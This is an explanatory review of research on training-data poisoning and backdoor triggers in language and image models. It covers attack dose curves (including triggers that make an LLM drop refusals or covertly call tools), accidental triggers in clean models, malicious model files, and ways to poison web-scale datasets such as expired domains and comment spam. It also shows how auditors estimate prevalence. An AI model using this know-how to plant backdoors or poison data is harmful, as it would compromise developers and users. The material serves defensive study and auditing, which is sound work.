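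In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether creating a trigger in a language model depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish when it saw the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

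Their closest experiment to classification used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase was present. Each answer counted as either compliance or refusal. Increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The equation they fitted to the results, with $k$ poisoned examples in a set of $n$, is

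$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

According to this equation, reaching an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other equations would fit the same range.

This test was also easier for the attacker than it may seem. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The clean data they increased a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions, which don't teach the model when to refuse. For an image classifier, by contrast, more clean data would include more correctly labeled stop signs.

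*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result for a trigger that makes a language model call a software tool without the user's knowledge. In 161 training runs, the researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples, not their fraction of the data, predicted success, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

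The threshold is about 25 examples for one task, 250 for another and 1,000 for a third. "Near-constant" means it changes little with the amount of clean data, though other training choices can change it a lot. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack success rate of 80% rose from 20 to 90.

Weight decay could make the fraction matter again. In the invented example, weight decay $\lambda$ shrinks $h$ at every step, including the many steps without a poisoned photograph. After very long training, the two forces balance:

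$$\lambda h = \frac{k}{N}\,(1-q)\,r^2.$$

For the sticker to overcome a margin of 5 with $\lambda = 0.0005$, the poisoned fraction $k/N$ must be at least 0.019%. That is about nine photographs in 50,000, but more than 900 in 5 million. Image classifiers often train with weight decay for hundreds of passes over the same data, while the models in Souly and colleagues' main experiment were still learning from new text when training ended. The near-constant count may therefore not apply to image classifiers. Neither Souly and colleagues nor *SilentCall* tested one.

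Later clean training can also remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports tests on a language model that went through several more training stages after the poisoned one. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger then worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, although each setting was run only once.

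### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Developers can also choose a training method that resists poisoning. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how well any such method can work. Suppose that even the most efficient learning method needs at least $n$ clean examples to classify a particular input correctly. The conjecture is that, with a training set of $N$ examples, no method can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to an unknown constant factor, and still classify that input correctly. It assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of clean data and can both add and remove examples.

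If $n$ is 5,000, for example, the limit is around 10 poisoned examples in a training set of 50,000 and around 1,000 in a set of 5 million. Intuitively, once one example in $n$ is poisoned, a sample just large enough to learn from will contain about one poisoned example on average.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simple tasks. In one, $m$ equally common inputs have unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorise them. A training set needs roughly $m$ examples to have a good chance of containing a given input. In a training set of size $N$, that input appears about $N/m$ times, and an attacker who changes those examples can remove all the evidence about its label. They also proved the conjecture for classes that form round, normally distributed clouds of points.

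The evidence from real images is indirect. One defence divides the training set into many parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote, so that one poisoned example can affect only one vote. If the conjecture is right, this defence should get stronger when the individual models need fewer examples to learn. Wang and colleagues reduced that need by altering the training images in different ways, and the number of poisoned examples the defence provably tolerates doubled on CIFAR-10 and tripled on a set of German road signs. This result agrees with the conjecture but doesn't test its main claim, that no defence can do much better.

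The conjecture's limit grows with the size of the training set, while the number of poisoned examples needed to create a trigger in language models stayed nearly constant. The two are compatible because the limit applies to the best possible defence, and ordinary training has no defence.

The memorisation task also suggests that a sticker trigger should need more poisoned examples as the dataset grows if the sticker also appears in clean photographs. Only correctly labelled photographs that contain the sticker directly contradict the poisoned ones. If one clean photograph in 10,000 contains a yellow square, there are about five in a set of 50,000 and 500 in a set of 5 million, and the attacker has to outweigh them. If the pattern never occurs in clean data, the attacker has no such photographs to outweigh. No experiment described here varied how often the trigger occurs naturally, so this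 remains a prediction.

### Poisoned data and natural features

A classifier is trained to learn which patterns go with which labels, and a trigger is one more such pattern. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) showed that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature. If 250 photographs labelled "speed limit" show a yellow sticker, an attacker may have added the stickers, or the road authority may put them on those signs. The training set could be the same in both cases. The few examples that contain a rare pattern can also share a label by chance.

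A person who notices that the stickered signs are really stop signs is assuming that labels should match what people see. Clean-label poisoning satisfies that assumption, so this check can't detect it. Khaddaj and colleagues concluded that every method for finding poisoned data relies on some such assumption, often unstated. For instance, a method that looks for outliers assumes that poisoned examples differ from clean ones more than clean ones differ from each other.

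They proposed a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They defined strength by the slope of a dose curve. Let $g(k)$ be the average output of models on inputs with a given feature when exactly $k$ training examples have that feature. Its strength at $k$ is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

Their detection method trains many models on random subsets of the data to estimate these slopes, then looks for a group of examples that strongly support each other's labels.

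Lelle's dose curve was steep between 17 and 24 poisoned examples, where each additional example raised the ASR by about eight percentage points, and flat between 25 and 50, where the ASR was already 100%. A trigger may therefore look weak if the slope is measured far above the threshold dose. This is less of a problem for Khaddaj and colleagues, since they measure a continuous output that can keep rising after every input has changed class. Their assumption can also fail at low doses, when a natural feature is stronger than the trigger.

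### Other patterns that activate the same backdoor

A poisoned model often responds to more than the planted pattern. Lelle tried 42 phrases on his poisoned classifiers. The planted phrase referred to a document in a series of internet standards, and references to other documents in that series worked almost as well, with a mean ASR of 96%. References of the same form to other standards averaged 17%. The model had apparently learned to respond to the name of the series. A different base model, Llama 3.2 1B, responded to almost any phrase that began with the first word of the planted phrase.

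In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues searched for such alternative triggers in image classifiers. They poisoned 5% or 10% of the training images with one of four kinds of trigger, including a small white square and a slight warping of the picture. For each finished model they did the following:

1. Record the activations in a late layer for clean images and for the same images with the planted trigger, and average the difference. They call this average the backdoor direction.
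2. Take a clean image and adjust its pixels step by step so that the model both outputs the target class and moves along the backdoor direction.
3. Limit the change to any pixel value to 32/255, or about 13% of the full range.

At the 10% poisoning rate, the altered images had an ASR between 63% and 100%. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the white square, their ASR was 99.8%, compared with 97.3% for the square itself. One defence reduced the ASR of the planted triggers to between 9% and 21%, but a new search for alterations that fool the repaired models still succeeded on 74% to 87% of images.

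Abad and colleagues conclude that poisoning creates a region inside the network that many different patterns can reach. Their evidence for this is weak, because their search calculates a separate change for every image. These changes fail the uniformity condition and resemble ordinary adversarial examples, which exist for clean models too. A standard adversarial search that ignored the backdoor direction also reached an ASR of 98% on the same kind of model, with a quarter of the pixel limit. They tested the planted patterns on clean models but don't report searching clean models with the same limits, so we can't tell how much of the success is due to poisoning.

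Lelle's phrases are better evidence because each one is fixed and works on most inputs. They also show why the number of working triggers is a poor measure of tampering. The internet standards series has thousands of documents, so a single insertion with 25 poisoned examples could produce thousands of triggers. If an auditor finds 50 working patterns, they may all come from one insertion, or from none if the same search finds as many in clean models.

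## Triggers found in models that nobody poisoned

An auditor who finds working triggers in a suspect model needs to know how many the same search would find in a clean one. Researchers have run such searches on public models and on models they trained themselves. Nearly all their figures estimate the search rate, because they fitted each pattern to the model it was tested on.

### A search of 54 downloaded models

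In the largest search, Tao and colleagues found 315 accidental triggers in 54 models, with at least one in each. Forty of the models classify images. The researchers drew these at random from larger public collections, 20 for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and 20 for CIFAR-10. The other 14 classify text.

They started from 20 published backdoor attacks and looked for triggers of the same forms in the clean models. For a patch, the altered image is

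$$g(x) = (1-m)\,x + m\,\delta,$$

where the mask $m$ is 0 where the original pixel stays and 1 where the pattern $\delta$ replaces it. The search goes as follows:

1. Choose a target class and a small set of ordinary images, 300 for ImageNet or 100 for CIFAR-10.
2. Apply the current mask and pattern to all of them, and compute the classification loss for the target class.
3. Add a penalty proportional to $(\text{size}/\beta)^b$, where $\beta$ is the size limit. The exponent $b$ is greater than 1, so the penalty climbs steeply as the change grows.
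4. Adjust the mask and pattern by gradient descent to lower the total, and repeat.
5. Measure the attack success rate (ASR) on the whole test set.

For colour filters and similar triggers, an encoder network turns the image into a list of features, one adjustable layer alters them, and a decoder turns the result back into an image.

A trigger counted only if it was no larger than the inserted trigger in the corresponding published attack. One inserted ImageNet patch, for example, covers 4.6% of the picture. On a clean VGG16, a common image network, the search found a patch that covers 0.9%, or about 22 by 22 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. With this patch added, the network assigned 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to the target class. A patch with no effect would score about 0.1%, since there are 1,000 classes.

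Results varied widely between trigger families. The table gives the figures for the 20 CIFAR-10 models, using the best result over five or six target classes for each model:

| Family | What the trigger does | Average ASR | Models at 75% or more | Models at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | Replaces half the picture with material from another | 99.95% | 20 | 20 |
| Invisible | Adds faint noise everywhere | 95.5% | 19 | 19 |
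| DFST | Changes the style, for example to sunrise light | 89.8% | 19 | 11 |
| Patch | Replaces a few pixels in a fixed place | 88.3% | 20 | 11 |
| Blend | Mixes in a faint image or random pattern | 86.4% | 14 | 13 |
| Dynamic | Places a patch that varies with the image | 83.6% | 15 | 8 |
| Reflection | Mixes in a second image like a reflection in glass | 79.7% | 14 | 1 |
| SIG | Adds faint stripes | 68.7% | 5 | 0 |
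| Filter | Applies a colour filter | 68.0% | 8 | 1 |
| Input-aware | Changes a few pixels, with shape and place varying | 57.7% | 4 | 0 |
| WaNet | Warps the image slightly | 31.5% | 0 | 0 |

Of these 220 combinations of model and family, 185 count as triggers at an ASR threshold of 50%, 138 at 75%, 84 at 90% and 55 at 95%. Tao and colleagues state no single threshold for their total of 315, so it shows that accidental triggers are common but can't be converted into a rate. The 20 composite triggers pass at every threshold and are also the ones a person is most likely to hesitate over.

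The search found a trigger in all 54 clean models, but the models come from only five data sets, so they are not independent draws from all clean models. If they were, the result would imply, with 95% confidence, that the search would find a trigger in more than 94% of clean models.

The results also depend on how well the researchers searched. Three existing search programs found only 24, 53 and 65 triggers in the same models, all of them patches. Tao and colleagues then invented a family of triggers that no published attack had used, which slightly change the image's frequency spectrum, and found one with an average ASR of 89.4% on the CIFAR-10 models. Other untried families may work too, so a search rate over "all possible triggers" is probably close to 1 and of little use to an auditor.

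### Trigger words

Gradient descent can't change a word by a small amount. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, describes the usual solution. The search program treats each trigger word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and pushes the mixture towards a single word.

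For all 14 text models, the search found triggers of at most ten words, with a reported attack success rate (ASR) above 80%. On three models trained on short film reviews, four-word triggers had an ASR above 94%. Classifiers that sort news into four topics needed triggers of two to six words.

The best-known example is the word "tomatoes". The researchers reported that inserting it into film reviews made one downloaded sentiment model misclassify 90% of the test set as negative. This figure overstates the effect if they included reviews from the target class, as they did with images. Half of the 25,000 test reviews are already negative, so "tomatoes" would have changed the label of about 80% of the positive ones. On the same basis, a one-word trigger with a reported attack success rate of 84.78% on another model would have changed about 70%.

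"Tomatoes" has no obvious connection with a bad film, although the model may have learned the association from the phrase "rotten tomatoes". Another trigger, "compelling refreshing refreshing", makes the model classify negative reviews as positive. The model has correctly learned that these words are evidence of a favourable review, but it gives them too much weight. A human reader would ignore them because they make no sense in context, so the trigger still meets the condition that a person's judgement stays the same.

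The 2022 version adds two models that analyse program code and reports an ASR above 80% on them with five inserted instructions. Its total is still 315 triggers, but for 56 models instead of 54.

### Nine pixels on small digit classifiers

In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues (2022) searched for triggers with a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. They gave the solver one digit image, treated a 3-by-3-pixel square as unknown, and asked for pixel values that would make the network output a chosen class. They then checked whether the same nine values worked on other images.

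The solver found a patch that makes a clean network with ten layers of ten neurons classify digits as "2", with an attack success rate (ASR) of 57.3%. The same patch had an ASR of 68.2% on a second clean network with twice as many neurons per layer. It did not work on two convolutional networks trained on the same data.

These figures probably underestimate the ASR a 3 by 3 patch can reach. Sun and colleagues set the program to stop at the first patch that worked on at least one of 16 images, not to search for the patch with the highest ASR. With the same settings, the patches they found on poisoned versions of the two networks had ASRs between 94.7% and 96.7%. An auditor using a threshold of 75% would therefore have flagged only the poisoned networks, while one using 50% would have flagged the clean networks too.

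A solver can in principle prove that a family contains no trigger, which gradient descent can't do, but this is feasible only for small networks. Even with these, Sun and colleagues gave up on a combination of image, position and class after half an hour.

### Patches on traffic signs

Results from TrojAI, the US government programme on detecting backdoors, look less alarming. Its researchers trained many classifiers on artificial pictures of traffic signs pasted onto photographs, with effects such as rain and fog. Some models were clean, and others had backdoors triggered by either a coloured polygon on the sign or a filter over the whole picture.

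The researchers optimised patches against both kinds of model and rendered the patches the same way as the training pictures. They placed square background patches 48, 32 or 16 pixels wide in the top right corner of a 256 by 256 pixel picture, covering about 3.5%, 1.6% or 0.4% of it. They also placed patches on the sign, covering 50–75%, 35–50% or 5–15% of its area. The smallest of these resemble the inserted polygons. They repeated each attack five times, with a random class of sign as the victim.

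The largest background patches worked consistently, apparently because the model treated the patch as the main sign. Medium patches worked slightly less well. The smallest typically had a median attack success rate below 20%, although some reached high rates. Small patches worked better on the sign than in the background.

Clean and poisoned models had similar ASR distributions, with the poisoned ones slightly lower on average. The main difference was that small and medium patches on the sign reached very high ASRs only on some poisoned models. Many of these patches were versions of the inserted trigger. When the victim class had an inserted trigger, 73% of the small sign patches with an ASR above 80% made the model classify images of that class as the trigger's target class, and most looked like the original polygon.

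After the researchers removed patches that shared a victim or target class with an inserted trigger, the two distributions were alike for every size and position. No remaining patch the size of the polygon had an attack success rate above 80%, whereas the inserted triggers almost always worked. The researchers concluded that accidental triggers exist but are weaker than inserted ones.

### Why the two studies differ

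For patches of similar size, the results differ less than the conclusions suggest. The VGG16 patch covers 0.9% of the image, which puts it between the small and medium background patches in TrojAI in size. Medium patches in TrojAI also often worked on clean models.

The clearest difference is the trigger family. Tao and colleagues tried up to 11 families on each image model and pasted the triggers directly into the finished image. The TrojAI result for small patches covers a single family, and each patch had to work despite rotation, fog and other effects. It also covers attacks on one victim class at a time. On ImageNet models, Tao and colleagues generally found lower ASRs for these attacks than for attacks on all classes at once. They also report the best of several target classes, which raises their figures further.

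Adversarial training makes patches harder to find, which probably explains some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. The TrojAI traffic-sign models had adversarial training at varying strengths, while most of the downloaded models had none. Tao and colleagues tested five adversarially trained ImageNet models. With weaker adversarial training, the search still found patches within the size limit with ASRs above 70%. With the strongest, the patch exceeded the size limit, but the model's accuracy on ordinary images was only 56%, against 76% for a normal model. The ASR for style triggers showed no steady trend, at 20% for a moderate strength of adversarial training and 60% for a higher one.

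The ASR threshold accounts for even less, because the best patch would also have passed the 80% threshold on 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models in the table above.

An auditor should therefore compare a suspicious pattern with patterns of the same kind in clean models. A small polygon that works on nearly every sign under realistic conditions would be unusual for a clean model, but a freely optimised patch that works on 90% of CIFAR-10 images would be unsurprising.

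### Patterns chosen in advance

Direct measurements of the fixed-pattern rate are scarcer. A few come from experiments with inserted triggers, where researchers sometimes apply the same trigger to a clean model for comparison. Gu and colleagues' yellow square, Abad and colleagues' patterns and Lelle's phrase all had little or no effect on clean models.

As a more systematic control, TrojAI's researchers replaced the optimised content of their patches with random noise, plain black or an unfamiliar traffic sign. In the background, black and noise patches had no effect at any size, and the unfamiliar sign did much worse than an optimised patch. On the sign itself, small patches with noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always had an ASR below 10%. Black patches sometimes did better, perhaps because they resemble something the model has learned or hide the part of the sign that matters.

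These experiments can't show how low the fixed-pattern rate is. If a pattern fails on ten clean models, its rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing the pattern on about 3,000 clean models without a single success. Trying thousands of random patterns on a few models takes much less computation and gives the average rate over those patterns.

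Patterns found by searching a different model are much more dangerous. Tao and colleagues optimised four triggers on three CIFAR-10 models at once, then applied them to five other models with different designs. Most had an attack success rate (ASR) above 70%, and the weakest cases were around 50%, against a floor of 10%. They also retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch with different settings. Smaller batches lowered the ASR by about 20 percentage points, but the old triggers still worked on roughly half the images or more.

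This counts as a fixed-pattern rate because the patterns were chosen before anyone had examined the new models. At a threshold of 50%, the rate is close to 1 for these patterns and close to 0 for random noise. The fixed-pattern rate therefore depends on where the pattern comes from, and an attacker who can train a similar model on similar data can find such patterns without access to the target.

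These results also limit what the additive model from the theory of random networks can explain. In that model, a pattern's effect is left over from the random starting weights, so a pattern that works on one network should usually fail on another. But networks with different starting weights responded to the same patterns, so the cause must be something they share.

### Shared data and model design

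Tao and colleagues consider the training data the main cause. Besides experimenting with different designs, they trained three models, each on a random 80% of the same training set. A patch found on one model had an ASR between 80.9% and 96.3% on the other two, and the patches for all three were mostly blue.

This is good evidence that the models learned a common feature from the data, but two such selections share about 80% of their images. The experiment doesn't show whether that feature exists in the world or only in this training set. The researchers also didn't change the composition of the data to see whether the triggers disappeared.

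The design of the model also matters. Triggers optimised on two ResNets worked better on a third ResNet than on networks of some other designs, and the same was true of two other families of networks. In another test, the researchers looked for triggers that make a model label dogs as cats. The trigger they found on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares, contained recognisable features of cats. Its ASR was 80.4% on that model and 72.4% on a ResNet-50. Triggers from the ResNet-50 looked like random pixels and rarely worked on the transformer.

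Accidental triggers may therefore be of two types. Some contain real features of the target class and work on many network designs. Others exploit how a particular kind of network responds to fine patterns.

A model's vulnerability to patches depends on how it is trained as well as on the data. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model to classify patched images correctly while a search program kept generating new patches against it. The ASR of the best patch fell from 95% to 27%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Composite triggers still worked on every image. Apparently a network can classify images without the features that patches exploit, but ordinary training doesn't remove them.

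### Near-linear regions

Random-looking triggers may arise because trained networks, like random ones, are nearly linear around many inputs. If the network has a similar slope around many images, one pattern raises the target score on all of them. The shared curvature that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found has a similar effect.

This explanation doesn't require the pattern to occur in the training data. It also fits the limited transfer of such triggers between networks of different designs, since those networks have different slopes. It doesn't explain why patches from three separately trained models are all blue, which suggests that the training data plays a role.

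### Objects that occur together

Some features of the training data predict a class without being part of it. TrojAI's researchers give the example of a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Schoolyards often have a football pitch nearby and military bases rarely do, so the model learns to treat a pitch as evidence of a school. Someone could then hide a base from the model by building a pitch there. A human analyst would still see a base, so the pitch would be an accidental trigger.

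A hypothetical example shows how strong such a trigger can be. Suppose that 40% of schoolyards and 1% of bases in the training data have a pitch. A classifier that adds up independent pieces of evidence should then raise its score for "school" by $\ln(0.40/0.01) \approx 3.7$ when a pitch is present. That is enough to change the label of every base whose margin is below 3.7. The classifier has learned the statistics correctly, and more data from the same source would confirm them. The trigger works because an attacker can add a pitch to a base without turning it into a school.

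The TrojAI researchers trained a vision transformer on more than a million satellite images in about 60 classes to look for such dependencies. They compared its error rates under different conditions, such as cloud cover and time of day. For military facilities, the error rate on pictures taken between 8 and 9 a.m. differed from the rate on the rest by 14.3 standard errors.

They had tried nearly 300 time windows for each class and kept the most extreme, which inflates the result. But even among 17,000 comparisons, the largest difference expected by chance is only about four standard errors. The dependence is therefore real, although the hour may be a proxy for something else, such as the region the satellite was passing over. It doesn't yet count as a trigger, because it concerns errors of any kind, and nobody has shown that making a picture look like early morning produces a particular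 wrong label.

### Labels that coincide by luck

Even if no word or object has any real connection with a class, a finite training set will contain some that appear to. Take an invented set of film reviews, half positive and half negative, with 10,000 rare words that each occur in exactly eight reviews. If the words have nothing to do with the labels, the probability that all eight reviews have the same label is

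$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 = \frac{1}{128}.$$

About 78 of the 10,000 words will therefore have a single label by luck, around 39 for each class. To a learning program, the data look the same as if someone had written 39 trigger words into eight negative reviews each. The number depends strongly on how often the words occur:

| Reviews containing each word | Chance that all have one label | Expected number among 10,000 words |
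|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 625 |
| 8 | 1 in 128 | 78 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 20 |
| 15 | 1 in 16,384 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 0.02 |

Chance triggers are also less likely when there are more classes. With ten equally common classes, the chance that all eight reviews containing a word share a label is only one in ten million. Luck is therefore a more plausible cause of triggers in a two-class sentiment model than in an ImageNet classifier, at least for single words or objects. However, pictures contain far more possible patterns than a vocabulary has words, which makes chance triggers more likely in image models.

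Few of the 78 words would work as triggers on their own. Eight examples is a small number, and in Lelle's experiment ten poisoned examples had no measurable effect. The reviews are also correctly labelled, so each one has only a small effect, as in clean-label poisoning.

A search can combine such small effects. If each of the 39 words found only in negative reviews lowers the score by 0.5, and a typical positive review has a margin of 4, one word won't change that review's label, but nine together will. The searches of text models allowed triggers of up to ten words. Finding a long trigger of unrelated words is therefore less surprising than finding a single word with the same ASR.

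Coincidences in the training data would also produce the transfer that Tao and colleagues observed. If all eight reviews containing a word have the same label, those that remain in any 80% sample of the data do too, so models trained on such samples would learn the same coincidence. Training two models on samples with no examples in common would distinguish coincidences from real associations. Coincidences would differ between the samples, while a real association, like the one between schools and football pitches, would appear in both.

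In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) study the same problem for language data. They call a task a competency problem if no word should reveal the label by itself, because the meaning always depends on the rest of the text. In such a task, any word that predicts the label by itself is an artefact of how people collected the data. They look for artefacts by testing whether the labels of texts containing a given word are more uneven than expected by chance.

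In the invented example, a test of this kind can't identify the cause of any one word's association with a label. With 10,000 words to test and a 5% risk of even one false alarm, a word must occur at least 19 times, always with the same label, before luck becomes an implausible explanation. A word that occurs only eight times can't reach that threshold, whether the cause was luck, a real association or an attacker who poisoned eight reviews.

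## How common inserted backdoors are in models in use

Nobody knows what share of the models in use contain an inserted backdoor. No study appears to have tested a random sample of these models and established which of the working triggers someone planted. Because accidental triggers can work as well as planted ones, proof of tampering has to come from the model's history, such as poisoned training files, altered training code or an attacker's confession.

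Reports of attacks on AI models often do not distinguish between malicious code in model files, poisoned data in real training sets, and classifiers that respond to a planted trigger. Only the classifiers count towards the prevalence of inserted backdoors, and they are the hardest of the three to confirm.

### Malicious code in model files

Many developers share models in Python's pickle format, whose files can contain instructions as well as weights. Loading a file runs its instructions, so an attacker can use a malicious file to steal passwords or take over a computer.

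Zhao, Hou and colleagues (*Models Are Codes*, 2024) scanned a copy of Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. Ali and Case (*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, 2026) loaded and ran 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three sites between March and May 2026, and recorded each model's requests to the operating system. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 on that site. The two studies used different methods and covered different uploads, so the higher rate in 2026 doesn't prove an increase.

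Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware. One gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer and didn't involve a classifier's behaviour. Users had downloaded it 108 times in the three days before the scan detected it. Its weights file was only 10 kilobytes, although the model it was supposed to be needs about 300 megabytes.

Conversely, a file without any malicious code can contain a backdoored model. Zhao and colleagues list safetensors, a format that stores only numbers, as safe from code injection. But an inserted backdoor is stored in the model's weights, which are numbers, so a safetensors file can hold it as easily as any other file can.

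### Poisoned data outside the laboratory

A few reports describe real poisoning, but none describes a trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, mention attackers who gradually changed what Gmail's spam filter treated as unwanted. They also cite press reports that a ByteDance intern sabotaged model training by altering code.

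Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning, of whom 17.3% said that one of their AI systems had been circumvented. When asked for details, most described data breaches or ordinary security problems, or gave too little information to classify. Only two described poisoning. One wrote vaguely of systems "retrained to provide false outputs". The other reported that a partner company's employees, who labelled the training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

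Two cases among 139 people can't be used to estimate a rate, because Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers through their own contacts and online communities. Practitioners may also miss attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Comissoneru, Swann and Xia (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and found that practitioners lacked tools to detect attacks on their machine-learning systems.

### Poisoning data from the open web

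There is better evidence that attackers could poison large training sets than that they have. Many image collections are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that some of the addresses belong to expired domains. Anyone who buys such a domain can replace its pictures, and everyone who downloads the collection afterwards gets the new ones.

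Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. That is far more than the number of poisoned examples that created triggers in most experiments, although the attacker can't change the captions. They also bought a few domains from each of ten such collections and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded the collections. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

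They also looked for signs that someone had already used this method by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In a collection of 3.3 million images, one domain matched this pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. These checks covered only one method of poisoning in two collections.

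Since then, the maintainers of six collections have published a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the file does) for each image. The most popular download program can now check these hashes. But the check can also reject harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in the older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three large collections published after the warning had no hashes.

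Attackers may also be able to get text into training sets by posting comments on web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in a language model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They posted no comments on live sites, and their estimate applies to language models, not image classifiers.

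### Scans for planted triggers

*CatchBackdoor* (2021) reports a scan of 200 public models that estimate age or gender from photographs. Most looked safe. The scan couldn't show whether the suspicious ones had inserted or accidental triggers.

*CLIBE* (2024) describes a scan of 49 text models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month. The scanner adjusts a model's weights until a few texts get a chosen label, then measures how uniformly other texts get that label too. It flagged three models, which the researchers then tested on texts containing three published kinds of trigger. Two of the models made few mistakes. The third, which detects toxic comments, misclassified 96% of the texts with one kind of trigger, which is based on how predictable the wording is to a language model. Users had downloaded this model more than 190,000 times in the previous month.

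The researchers suspected a planted backdoor and informed Hugging Face, but they had no evidence about how the model came to behave this way. An accidental trigger could produce the same result. If they were right, one of the 49 models had an inserted trigger. Even if the 49 were a random sample, that would be compatible with a prevalence anywhere from 0.05% to 11%.

Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". By January 2026, applying TrojAI's detectors to models from public repositories had revealed no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. That finding does not rule out an isolated backdoor in an obscure model.

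### What a scan that finds nothing can show

Suppose that a share $p$ of all models carry an inserted trigger, and an auditor tests $n$ randomly chosen models with a perfect scanner. The probability that none of them has an inserted trigger is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$, so

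$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three. If 1,000 models yield no inserted trigger, prevalence is probably below 0.3%.

Real scanners miss some backdoors. If a scanner detects a share $s$ of them, its sensitivity, then each model produces a confirmed detection with probability $ps$. Replacing $p$ with $ps$ in the equation gives $p \approx 3/(ns)$. With 1,000 models and a sensitivity of 80%, the limit is $3/800$, or about 0.4%. The limit for other cases is as follows:

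| Models scanned, none confirmed | Sensitivity 100% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.9% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% | 0.60% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.037% | 0.060% | 0.30% |

Ali and Case checked their system's sensitivity by running other scanners on 10,000 models and inspecting every model those scanners flagged. Eight models turned out to be malicious, and their system had caught five of them. This suggests a sensitivity of 63%, but with only eight cases the true figure could be anywhere from 24% to 91%. It could be even lower if all the scanners missed the same malicious models.

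The limit applies only to the population the auditor sampled. Scanning 1,000 popular models reveals little about new uploads from unknown accounts, where attackers may be more active. Rates can also differ greatly between sites. Ali and Case found no malicious models among 30,000 from ModelScope, another model-sharing site, although they would have expected about 12 at the rate they found on Hugging Face.

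The rule also assumes that the models are independent. If the 1,000 models are all adapted from ten base models and inherit any backdoor from them, the sample is effectively ten models and the limit is 26%.

Prevalence also depends on whether models are weighted by popularity. If ten of 100,000 models on a site have inserted triggers, 0.01% of the models are backdoored. But if one of those ten accounts for 5% of all downloads, at least 5% of downloads are of a backdoored model. An auditor concerned with models in use should therefore sample in proportion to use.

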